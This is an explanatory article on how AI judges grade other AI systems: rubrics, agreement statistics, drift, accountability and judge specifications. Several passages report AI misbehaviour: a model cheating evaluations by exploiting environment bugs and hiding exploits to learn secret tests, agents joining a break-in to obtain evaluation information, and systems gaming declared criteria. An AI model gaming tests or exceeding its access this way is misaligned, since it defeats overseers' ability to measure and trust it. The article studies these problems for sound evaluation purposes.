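# Checking whether AI judges follow their declared criteria, and what to do when they drift

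## What is an AI judge, and how can it depart from its criteria?

An AI judge is an AI model, or an agent built on one, that grades the output of another AI system, called the judged system. Its verdict may be a score, a ranking against other outputs, or a pass or fail. Most judges are large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and they work from written instructions. Developers turned to them because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures work only when someone can say in advance what a right answer looks like. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text.

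AI judges' verdicts now guide a good deal of AI development. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists their use in comparing models on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), filtering machine-written training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a higher reward. Judges also work in live products. *Evaluation by Judge Agent*, a design pattern for software teams, puts a judge at a release gate, where it grades an output before users see it, and recommends tracking its scores over time to spot declining quality. The effect of a wrong verdict depends on where the judge is used. On a benchmark, it changes a model's ranking. At a release gate, it lets a bad reply reach a customer, and in training, it rewards the next model for making the same mistake.

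### One prompt or many steps

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three ways of presenting a case to a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to either format. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many systems, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgements, but it can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift if the judge model changed. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only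 3 of 20 when given a reference answer. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging.

All of these formats can run from a single prompt. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being judged, C is everything else in the prompt (criteria, reference answer, earlier messages) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge sees only the prompt, which is enough to decide whether a reply answers a question, but not enough when the verdict depends on a fact outside the prompt. For example, a coding agent may report that it fixed a bug when the files on disk are still broken, or a medical text may give a dose that the judge cannot confirm from what it learned in training.

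An agent judge can gather missing evidence. Suppose a support reply tells a customer that a refund has gone through. A judge with a single prompt can assess only whether this sounds plausible. An agent judge starts from a state s₀, which holds the reply and its context. It takes an action a₀, such as querying the payments database, and receives an observation o₀, such as that no refund exists. It adds this observation to the state, which becomes s₁. It continues in this way until it stops at some step T and derives the verdict from s_T. You et al. do not count repetition as agency. If five copies of a model each give an overall score and the majority wins, no copy has obtained evidence or tested a particular claim. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes an early agent judge by Zhuge et al. that graded coding agents on 55 development tasks. It followed the agents' intermediate steps and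 recorded which of the user's requirements each agent had met.

Some agent judges follow a fixed sequence of checks, and others choose each check based on the last result. Adaptive judges can examine different evidence when they evaluate the same output twice, so verifying their work requires a record of their steps as well as the verdict.

### Agreement with people, without a rubric

The early case for AI judges rests largely on a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-bench, collected answers from six chat models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human voter in 85% of the cases without ties, while two human voters agreed in 81%. These figures are the basis for the claim of over 80% agreement with human preferences. With ties included, they fell to 66% and 63%,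 against 33% for random choice. The study measured agreement with people, and its prompt gave GPT-4 little to follow. The prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but didn't define them or explain how to weigh them when they conflict. The human voters read much the same instruction. Zheng and colleagues credited GPT-4 with a "relatively stable internal rubric", but nobody had written that rubric down, and they acknowledged that they had combined several dimensions of quality into one metric. The study therefore could not test whether GPT-4 followed a declared rubric.

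A rubric is the written set of criteria for a verdict, with a scale for each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the question. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, and the paper classes MT-bench as holistic. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension, such as accuracy or tone. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question, which makes it the easiest to check because a person can compare one output with one criterion and see whether the judge was right.

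### The refund judge and its four faults

Imagine an online shop whose policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery. A chatbot drafts replies to customers, and a judge grades each draft on three yes/no criteria:

1. The reply states the correct refund deadline.
2. The reply makes no promise that the policy forbids.
3. The reply answers the customer's question.

A draft passes only if it meets all three. If it gives the 30-day deadline and answers the question but offers to refund the postage, which is against policy, it fails. These are declared criteria because the shop wrote them down and fixed them before the verdict, and whoever checks the judge can read them.

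Now suppose a manager sees a verdict that looks wrong. Four different faults could lie behind it.

The shop may never have declared a criterion. If it only tells the judge to decide whether the reply is good, the judge might pass a friendly reply that gives the wrong deadline. The manager could dislike that verdict but could not show that it broke a rule.

Criteria can also leave a case open. Suppose a customer asks how to change a delivery address, and the reply explains how without mentioning refunds. The reply fails a literal reading of the deadline criterion because it states no deadline, but a more sensible reading applies the criterion only when refunds come up. The fault is in the drafting, since both verdicts fit the text and neither shows that the judge departed from it.

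In other cases, the criteria determine the correct verdict, but the judge does not apply them. For example, a reply gives the wrong deadline, 14 days, and the judge passes it because the rest is clear and polite. The judge might also fail a correct reply for being curt, although no criterion mentions tone. How often judges make such errors has to be measured. Chen and colleagues likewise treat the quality of a rubric and how faithfully a judge applies it as separate problems.

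Finally, the judge may have applied the criteria at first but changed since, which is called judge drift. In January it failed the 14-day reply, and in June it passes the same reply under the same three criteria. One possible cause is that the company hosting the underlying model updated it, which sometimes happens without notice.

A single bad verdict looks the same in all four cases, so the manager has to find the cause by checking several things in order. The first is whether any written condition bears on this reply. If one does, the next is whether two careful people who had only the rubric would reach the same answer. If they would, the last is whether the judge's verdict matches theirs, and whether it matched when the judge graded this reply before. The order matters because the cases need different repairs. If the deadline criterion is ambiguous and the shop swaps in a stronger model,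 the new judge will settle the ambiguity in some new way, and the shop may mistake the difference for progress. A shop that declared no criteria can notice that verdicts have changed but has no standard for calling the change a decline.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a judge applies its criteria, checkers usually compare its verdicts with human labels on the same outputs. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the two match. Agreement can be badly misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, if people fail 10 of 100 refund replies and the judge passes all 100, agreement is 90% even though the judge caught none of the bad replies.

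Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each side kept its own pass rate but chose which replies to pass at random. Here the people pass 90% of replies and the judge passes 100%, so by chance they would both pass a reply 0.90 × 1.00 = 90% of the time and both fail one 0.10 × 0 = 0% of the time. That makes p_e 0.90, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0. A judge that, like the people, fails 10 replies, and is right about 5 of them, has the same 90% agreement but a kappa of 0.44.

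| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that fails 10 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed, of 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Bad replies failed, of 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72% |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Kappa can also mislead when failures are rare, because it can be near zero even when raw agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their bounds, Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations but −0.01 on violations that affect the system environment. Environment violations hardly ever occurred, so expected chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero, even though raw agreement stayed high.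 A kappa near zero can therefore come from a judge that never detects a violation or from a test set with too few violations to show whether the judge can detect them.

Some researchers drop kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 for human labels on deliberately lopsided sets. PABAK is a version of kappa adjusted for rare classes, and with two possible verdicts it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate stays low when one verdict dominates. Both avoid kappa's collapse, but they can mislead anyone who uses them to approve a judge. In the table, PABAK is the same for the useless refund judge and the one that catches half the bad replies, and AC1 is slightly higher for the useless one.

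*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Kappa was made for two raters of equal standing, so if the correct verdicts are known, it is better to measure the judge's accuracy against them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good replies that the judge passes and the share of bad replies that it fails, so the judge that passes everything gets 50%, the same as a coin flip. This seems the better choice for the refund judge, as long as the human labels are correct. With only 10 bad replies, however, each one moves the score by five percentage points, and no formula can make up for having too few bad replies in the test set. Reports should always give the counts alongside the score.

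Published gaps between agreement and kappa also need care, because chance may not fully explain them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-bench went with a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but they put chance agreement there at about one third, which would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes cases that people called a tie. Kappa probably includes those cases, and if so, ties explain much of the remaining gap.

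### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict whenever it grades the same output under the same conditions. It is valid if its verdicts track what they are supposed to measure. The refund judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable, but it is useless because its verdicts don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

Real judges can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average score of nine human annotators were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and LLaMA scored the answers 23 points too high on average. These are weak judges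 by current standards, and all the answers came from one very small model, so the figures are weak evidence about stronger judges. However, Norman and colleagues found the same problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which many companies use as a judge. Its test-retest reliability was 0.988, close to the maximum of 1, but when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points over an even split. Repeating the test would not expose this bias, because the judge would repeat it.

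For the refund judge, validity means following the three declared criteria. The human labels it is compared with must therefore come from people who applied those criteria to each reply. If the labellers judged replies by general impression, as the MT-bench voters did, a high score would show that the judge shares their impressions, and a judge that followed the criteria strictly might well score lower.

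## Why is a judge without declared criteria an unaccountable authority?

A judge that decides which replies reach customers, or which behaviour earns a reward in training, has authority over the systems it grades and, through them, over people. Because its verdicts have consequences, someone should be accountable for them, which means answering for them against a standard. As the refund example showed, without a declared standard people cannot show that a verdict is wrong or that the judge has drifted, so they have no grounds for an appeal, and an auditor has nothing to compare the verdicts with.

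### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge would hardly matter if all competent judges reached the same verdicts. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do in *TraderBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work. They had three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, grade the same set of GPT-5.2's answers. Because the answers stayed the same, any difference in the scores came from the judging.

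| Section of the benchmark | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Analytical reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
| Options trading | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Crypto trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 66.5 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 11.3 |

On knowledge retrieval, where agents look up company data and calculate with it, the judges' scores differed by nearly 29 points out of 100. Scores for crypto trading barely differed, because a formula calculates them from the agent's simulated returns and losses. The judges also gave fairly similar scores on options trading. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is probably because much of it consists of numbers that a judge can verify. The judges' overall scores spanned 11.3 points, slightly more than the gap between the first and sixth of the 12 models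 on the benchmark's leaderboard. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a lenient judge's scores would not solve the problem, because Gemini-3-Flash was the most generous judge on retrieval and GPT-5.2 was the most generous on reasoning.

The retrieval section has only 18 tasks, and the answers come from a single run, so other tasks might produce a smaller gap. The comparison also complicates the argument for declared criteria, because the judges disagreed even though the section already used a rubric alongside exact matching of answers. A rubric does at least let people settle the disagreement by applying it to the disputed answers themselves and seeing which judge departed from it. Yuan and colleagues recommend calibrating judges against human experts but report no such comparison for these three, so their results can't show which score is right.

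A scoring rule written by people can matter just as much. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them raises the estimate to about 71 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to over 270.

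These values differ because of a scoring rule, not an AI judge. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement, and the 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. But METR stated its rule and published all three results, so a reader who thinks the rule is too harsh can say why and see how much it changes the result. If METR had published only one of the numbers, without the rule, readers could not have known there was anything to dispute.

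### Answering to someone

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives a standard definition from the study of government. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. The forum does not have to impose them itself, so an audit office can expose waste and leave the penalty to parliament.

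By this definition, explaining a score is not enough to make a judge accountable. METR's report on Sol explains its scoring in detail, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight or accountability.

When an AI judge gives the verdict, it is not obvious who the actor is, because the refund judge can justify its verdict but has nothing to lose if the justification is bad. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that accountability has to rest with the people or organisations that operate AI agents, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. In the refund example, the shop is the actor and the checker is the forum. If the judge passes a reply with the wrong deadline, the shop has to explain why and may have to withdraw the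 judge.

Bovens's definition doesn't state what the forum should judge by. A later paper, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "formulating and applying normative standards" as part of accountability. But Olsen's wording would allow the forum to formulate its standard after the event. Suppose the shop told its judge only to pass good replies. After a complaint, the checker could decide that a good reply must state the correct deadline, and condemn the verdict on that ground. That may be a sensible way to improve the judge, but it doesn't show that the earlier verdict broke a rule. Another checker might care more about tone and approve the same verdict, and the shop could then cite whichever checker suited it.

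Some of a judge's faults are visible without declared criteria. A judge that prefers whichever of two answers comes first contradicts itself when someone swaps them, and anyone can use arithmetic to show that it accepted a wrong sum. The argument for declared criteria therefore applies to verdicts that depend on what someone counts as good, which neither logic nor plain fact can settle. Developers also need AI judges most for these verdicts, since a simple program can check a sum.

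### Matching the declared rule

A declared rule also has to govern what officials do. Lon Fuller sets out this requirement, among others, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), a work of legal philosophy. He describes an inept king called Rex, whose failures show what a system of rules needs to count as law. Fuller lists eight failures. A king can have no rules and decide every case ad hoc, or he can keep the rules from the people they affect. Rules can also apply retroactively, be impossible to understand, contradict each other, demand the impossible or change so often that nobody can act on them. The eighth failure is a lack of congruence, meaning that officials do not administer the rules as announced.

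Several of these failures have close counterparts in AI judging. A shop that asks its judge only whether a reply is good has no rules. A checker who invents a deadline criterion after the verdict and uses it to condemn that verdict is applying a rule retroactively. A judge that has the deadline criterion in its prompt and still passes a reply promising 14 days lacks congruence. Most tests of AI judges check for this last failure, and they can't begin until someone has declared a rule.

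The analogy is limited because Fuller was concerned with citizens, who need to know the law to plan their lives, and a chatbot is not a citizen. But AI judges also affect people who make plans. A developer may spend months on a product that a judge then fails, and a customer may post a parcel back because a judge approved an answer that gave the wrong deadline.

Törnberg develops similar requirements for groups of AI agents that work together over long periods. The second of his seven proposed principles is that authority should come from explicit rules and stay open to challenge. His main example is a scientific journal in which AI agents write, review and edit the papers. An editor agent would keep that role only while its record justified it. The journal would log each decision with its reasons, and an independent appeal could overturn the decision.

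Appeals and recorded reasons both depend on a declared standard. Without one, an appeal body can only replace the first judge's preference with its own. A declared standard also means that a recorded reason gives the losing side something specific to contest. *Evaluation by Judge Agent* gives an example in which a judge grades another agent's code review, scoring it 9 out of 10 for correctness and noting a misunderstanding on line 47. Anyone who disagrees can look at line 47, but they would have much less to check if the judge had just called the review fairly good.

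Törnberg has built a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which keeps its rules in a versioned document that software can read and records its decisions in a public log. He reports no results from it, and he says that whether principles taken from human institutions work for AI agents is still an empirical question. His paper supports the argument as a reasoned proposal, but there is not yet evidence that judges under such rules decide better.

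### Experts who cannot state their rules

An experienced editor can often tell that an article is bad without being able to list the rules it breaks. Much expert knowledge is tacit like this, and people who use it well cannot fully put it into words. If good judgement is also tacit, written criteria could make an AI judge worse, because it would score whatever is easy to write down and neglect the rest. GPT-4 reached its agreement with human voters on MT-bench using a list of undefined qualities, which suggests that a judge can do useful work without precise rules.

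Fuller gives this objection some support in *The Morality of Law*, where he argues that people can recognise what is bad without knowing what would be perfect. If a workmate asks for a hammer, we know not to pass a screwdriver or a length of rope, even if we don't know what the job is. But the example also suggests that a standard can be useful without being complete. The three refund criteria set only minimum conditions for a reply, and a checker can catch a judge that ignores them even if nobody can define excellent customer service.

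Worked examples can cover some of what the criteria leave out. The shop could collect replies that its best staff have passed or failed and treat them as precedents, much as courts do with earlier cases. A checker could then test whether the judge treats a new reply the same way as the most similar precedents. Fuller's 1969 reply to his critics supports holding a judge to its past decisions. He wrote that a government faithful to the rule of law must also respect the expectations it has created by how it handled situations that no announced rule covers.

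Precedents still don't settle which similarities count. A new reply might resemble a passed example in its tone and a failed one in how vaguely it describes the deadline. To explain which similarity matters, someone has to name the feature and so start writing a criterion. The examples may also go out of date, since people often change their criteria as they see more outputs.

Experts will still support some verdicts they cannot explain, and people have to take those on trust. They have some reason to trust a human expert, who may lose a job or a reputation by often being wrong. As Törnberg points out, operators can copy an AI agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, so a bad reputation affects it less. There is therefore less reason to rely on an AI judge's tacit judgement than on that of the experts it imitates, unless its verdicts have a long record of matching theirs.

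### Criteria as targets

Declared criteria can also invite gaming. If the refund chatbot learns that replies pass when they state the deadline, it may state the deadline in every reply, even to customers who only want to change their address. Törnberg accepts that his own proposals carry this risk, since agents may optimise for the measures used to determine their authority. He also cites economics research on how rewarding measurable activity can reduce contributions that are harder to see.

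The shop can reduce the risk by showing the criteria to the checker but not to the chatbot. This is compatible with Bovens's account, in which an actor answers to a specific forum. He distinguishes accountability from transparency because information can be open to everyone without anyone in particular examining it. The checker needs the full rubric, but the judge can be accountable to the checker without the chatbot seeing it.

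But keeping the criteria from the judged system may be difficult. A chatbot trained on thousands of verdicts can learn what earns a pass without seeing the rubric. More capable systems may also search for it. METR found that Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain information about the evaluation system.

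Secrecy can also be unfair. On this point the reply conflicts with Fuller, who counts hiding rules from the people they affect as a failure to make law. The conflict hardly arises when one shop owns both the chatbot and the judge. It is serious when an outside body's verdict decides whether a developer can sell its product. That body could publish its criteria and keep the test cases secret, as examiners publish a syllabus but not the exam paper. The developer would then know the rules, but could also train the product to satisfy their wording.

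The shop still has reason to declare its criteria. A system trained on a judge's verdicts tends to learn whatever the judge rewards, which may be length or a confident tone. Without declared criteria, the shop has no agreed way to tell this gaming from real improvement. Gaming is possible where the criteria differ from what the shop wants, and the shop can correct that difference only if it knows what the criteria are. For most uses, it is better to give the checker everything and the judged system only what fairness to its developer requires.

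### Criteria as a front

An employer who has already chosen a candidate can usually find reasons that fit the job advertisement. An AI judge might likewise fail a reply for being curt but report that it broke the deadline criterion. Törnberg notes that sociologists have found a similar pattern in human organisations, where formal structures can become detached from what people do. If a judge does this, declared criteria could do harm, because the written reasons would lead people to trust verdicts that had other causes.

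The checker can run behavioural tests instead of relying on the judge's explanation, which is what people doubt. For example, the checker can make a curt reply friendlier without changing the deadline and see whether the verdict changes. Declared criteria make such tests possible because they specify what should affect the verdict. Under the shop's three criteria, a friendlier tone should make no difference. If the judge had been told only to pass good replies, a changed verdict would not show that it had departed from its instructions, because tone might reasonably be part of what makes a reply good.

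These tests can miss a hidden reason that the checker never thought to vary. They also cannot show whether the criteria are acceptable. Fuller held that his requirements apply to any legal system, even one with mistaken or evil aims. Törnberg makes a similar point about experiments on AI institutions, which can measure whether agents stick to an objective but not whether the objective is legitimate. The shop could try to pay out less money by adding a fourth criterion, that a reply must not mention refunds unless the customer asks. A judge that applied it faithfully would pass every behavioural test, but customers or a regulator could still object to the criterion if the shop had to show it to them.

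## What must a judge's specification say before anyone can check it?

To check a verdict, a person must be able to work out what it should have been without asking the judge. A list of criteria is rarely enough for that. Suppose a draft tells a customer that she can return her order until 12 March. The correct deadline depends on the delivery date, so the checker has to know whether the refund judge could consult the order record. Such points are settled in the judge specification, which consists of the rubric and everything else that determines a verdict.

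### The parts of a specification

Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and verifiable, meaning that different people can apply them and get the same result. These properties concern how the criteria are worded and arranged. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also includes the trade-offs that a judge may make between criteria, and *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes rules of evidence and a code that identifies the exact version. A specification that an outsider could check needs all of these, along with conditions for deferral and a named owner.

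| Part | Entry for the refund judge |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The reply states the correct refund deadline, if it discusses refunds; makes no promise that the policy forbids; answers the customer's question |
| Scale | Pass, fail or not applicable, for each criterion |
| Rule for combining criteria | The reply passes only if it fails no criterion |
| Admissible evidence | The customer's message, the draft, the order record, and the refund policy in force that day |
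| Conditions for deferral | If the order record is missing or the policy does not cover the case, the judge passes it to a member of staff |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model release, its settings and the full text of the prompt |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who approves changes and answers for the verdicts |

Changing any one of the first five entries alone can change a verdict. A good reply with a 14-day deadline fails under this combining rule, but would pass if two criteria out of three were enough. The "not applicable" option settles the earlier case of the reply about changing an address. The evidence entry ties the policy to a date because the shop may change it, and a reply that was right in January would then look wrong in June.

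The specification needs an owner, someone with the authority to decide what an unclear criterion means. None of the three definitions above includes one. Without an owner, if the checker and the judge's operators read a criterion differently, they cannot settle whether the verdict was wrong.

### Five tests for each criterion

A specification can have every part and still contain a criterion that nobody can apply. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give an example close to the refund judge. If a rubric asks only for a helpful, factual and clear response, a judge may reward a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. Their framework tests each criterion for five properties:

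- Atomicity: the criterion measures one behaviour. "States the correct deadline politely" measures two, so a fail would not show which was missing.
- Internal consistency: its conditions do not contradict each other. No reply could quote the whole refund policy and also stay under 50 words.
- Observability: the judge can settle it from the record. "The customer will be satisfied" depends on something that has not happened yet.
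- Operationalizability: a judge can tell concretely what earns a high or low score. "Handles the refund well" gives it nothing to look for.
- Unambiguous scope: it is clear when the criterion applies. The shop's original deadline criterion lacked this, because it left open whether a reply about an address had to mention refunds.

Three language models decide by majority vote whether a criterion has each property. A rubric's score is the average number of the five properties that its criteria have. The paper defines "observable" inconsistently. The main text lets an observable criterion rely on any context supplied with the case, but the appendix limits it to the prompt and the response, without outside knowledge. The refund deadline criterion meets the main text's definition if the judge has the policy, but it fails the appendix's.

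Roy and colleagues then measured how rubrics performed in use. They compared six methods of producing rubrics, including their own, on four datasets of human preferences. To measure reliability, they checked whether three judge models agreed, whether one judge repeated its verdicts, and whether rewording a criterion changed the scores. For preference fit, they tested whether the rubric helped a judge predict which response people preferred. For robustness, they measured how easily a bad response could earn a high score. An attacking model wrote 500 responses per criterion, designed to score well while violating the criterion's intent. The fool rate is the share of these responses that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed as exploits.

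| Method | Properties passed, of 5 | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's α) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 44% |

Krippendorff's α is a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two raters. In these results, well-formed criteria did not reliably produce agreement. CritiQ's rubrics had the best structure in the table but nearly the worst agreement, while AutoRule's had the worst structure but respectable agreement. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed fairly well but were the easiest to fool, so agreement did not protect against exploitation either. Auto-Rubric's low fool rate is less impressive than it looks, because its criteria applied to only 3% of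 prompts in the dataset where Roy and colleagues measured how often they applied.

The five properties are therefore a check on drafting, and a rubric that passes still needs testing with the judge that will use it. Specific wording can even help an attacker by providing a precise target, which is how Roy and colleagues explain the 46.4% fool rate of their own unrepaired rubrics. They lowered the rate to 36.0% by adding limits on when a criterion applies, statements of what not to reward, and caps on the score. Agreement between judges barely fell, from 0.531 to 0.519. The absolute rates are less certain, because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifying model flagged. Preference fit also matters little for the refund judge, because Roy and colleagues exclude hard policy constraints from their scope and a customer may well prefer the reply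 that promises too much.

### When criteria conflict

The shop's combining rule determines whether a draft may go out, but it doesn't rank drafts. Suppose the judge must choose between two drafts that both fail. One gives the right deadline but makes a forbidden promise to refund the postage, and the other makes no forbidden promise but gives the wrong deadline. A judge that picks the first has treated getting the deadline right as more important than avoiding the promise, though nobody at the shop decided that. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner without declaring the extra premise that the choice requires.

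Their example compares two answers to the question of which is larger, 66 or 11, on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. Answer A scores (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) and answer B scores (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), so A is more complete and B is more concise. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives x = (0, 1, 0, −1, 0). With w as the list of weights, A's lead is w·x = w₂ − w₄, the weight on completeness minus the weight on concision. If those weights are 0.3 and 0.1, A leads by 0.2. If they are reversed, B leads by 0.2, and if they are equal, the answers tie. A rubric without weights allows all three results, so it doesn't determine which answer should win.

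Pan and colleagues count a verdict as supported only if every permitted weighting favours the same answer. When the rubric declares no trade-offs, they use the strict Pareto rule. An answer wins if it dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer is better on some criterion, the judge must defer.

TradeoffBench tests whether judges apply the Pareto rule correctly. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the answers score the same in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345. In the main test, the judges saw only which answer had won each criterion, not the answers themselves. They were told to apply the Pareto rule and explicitly forbidden to use weights, priorities or majority voting. Because the judges didn't have to score the answers themselves,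 any mistake had to come from applying the rule.

Six openly available models, run without extended reasoning, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, 577 choices favoured the same answer in both orders. All 577 went to the answer that had won more criteria, which matched the majority rule that the prompt had banned. Many other choices depended on labels, and GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer was labelled A in 766 pairs.

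Defaulting to majority voting assumes that all criteria matter equally. If A wins four criteria and B wins one, equal weights of 0.2 put A ahead by 0.6. But if B's criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, B leads by 0.2. That weighting would be reasonable if B's criterion were correctness.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the fault when the prompt declared the rule. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicting scores. Reasoning helped less when the prompt declared no rule. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the Pareto rule in its prompt, it named no winner in any of the 400 judgements. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 judgements, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it did not state the premise behind its choice. The two prompts asked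 for different output formats, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. The tasks are artificial, so the results don't show how often judges do this in everyday use.

A shop that needs a winner can declare trade-offs without fixing exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated responses on four criteria and chose an overall winner. They allowed each criterion any weight between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one then always leads, because the three weigh at least 0.60 together and the fourth at most 0.40. The share of comparisons the rule could decide rose from 78.0% to 80.5%. But the new verdicts contradicted people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the Pareto rule. A declared trade-off can therefore still be wrong, though others can see and dispute it.

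### Whose scores count

An exact rule can also produce the wrong verdict if the scores it combines come from someone who reads the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues showed this using only human ratings, from a dataset called MultiPref. Four people compared the same two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each gave an overall preference. When the researchers applied the Pareto rule to one person's own ratings, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they used the average ratings of the other three people instead, the result contradicted it in 780 (28.8%). Ratings from a single other person produced a similar gap, so averaging was not the cause.

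The 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is, since people tend to make an overall choice that fits the ratings they have just given. But the rule was the same in both conditions, so the rise must come from differences between the raters. A specification that only names a quality such as helpfulness therefore leaves much of the verdict undetermined. It should define the quality, add scored examples, or name the people whose interpretation counts.

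Careful raters may also find more than one score reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate. Checkers usually ask several people to choose one option for each output, merge their choices into a single "gold label", and measure the judge's agreement with it. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, in which each rater selects every reasonable option. On a yes/no criterion, a rater can then select both answers, which a forced choice would not record.

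Making raters choose one verdict when both are reasonable can make the better judge look worse. Suppose 20 of 100 refund replies only explain how to change an address, and both pass and fail are reasonable for those 20 under the original deadline criterion. The human raters have to choose, and they pass all 20. One judge fails all 20 and gets the other 80 right, so it agrees with the raters on 80% of the replies. Another passes all 20 but makes 10 real errors on the rest, so it agrees on 90%. With response sets, which let raters mark both verdicts as reasonable, the first judge scores 100% and the second still scores 90%.

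Guerdan and colleagues describe the rating process as O = F(Eθ*). Here θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would give on careful reading, E adds their lapses of attention, and F turns each set into a single choice. O is what the checker sees. They make the simplifying assumption that E and F are the same for every rater. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for indeterminacy.

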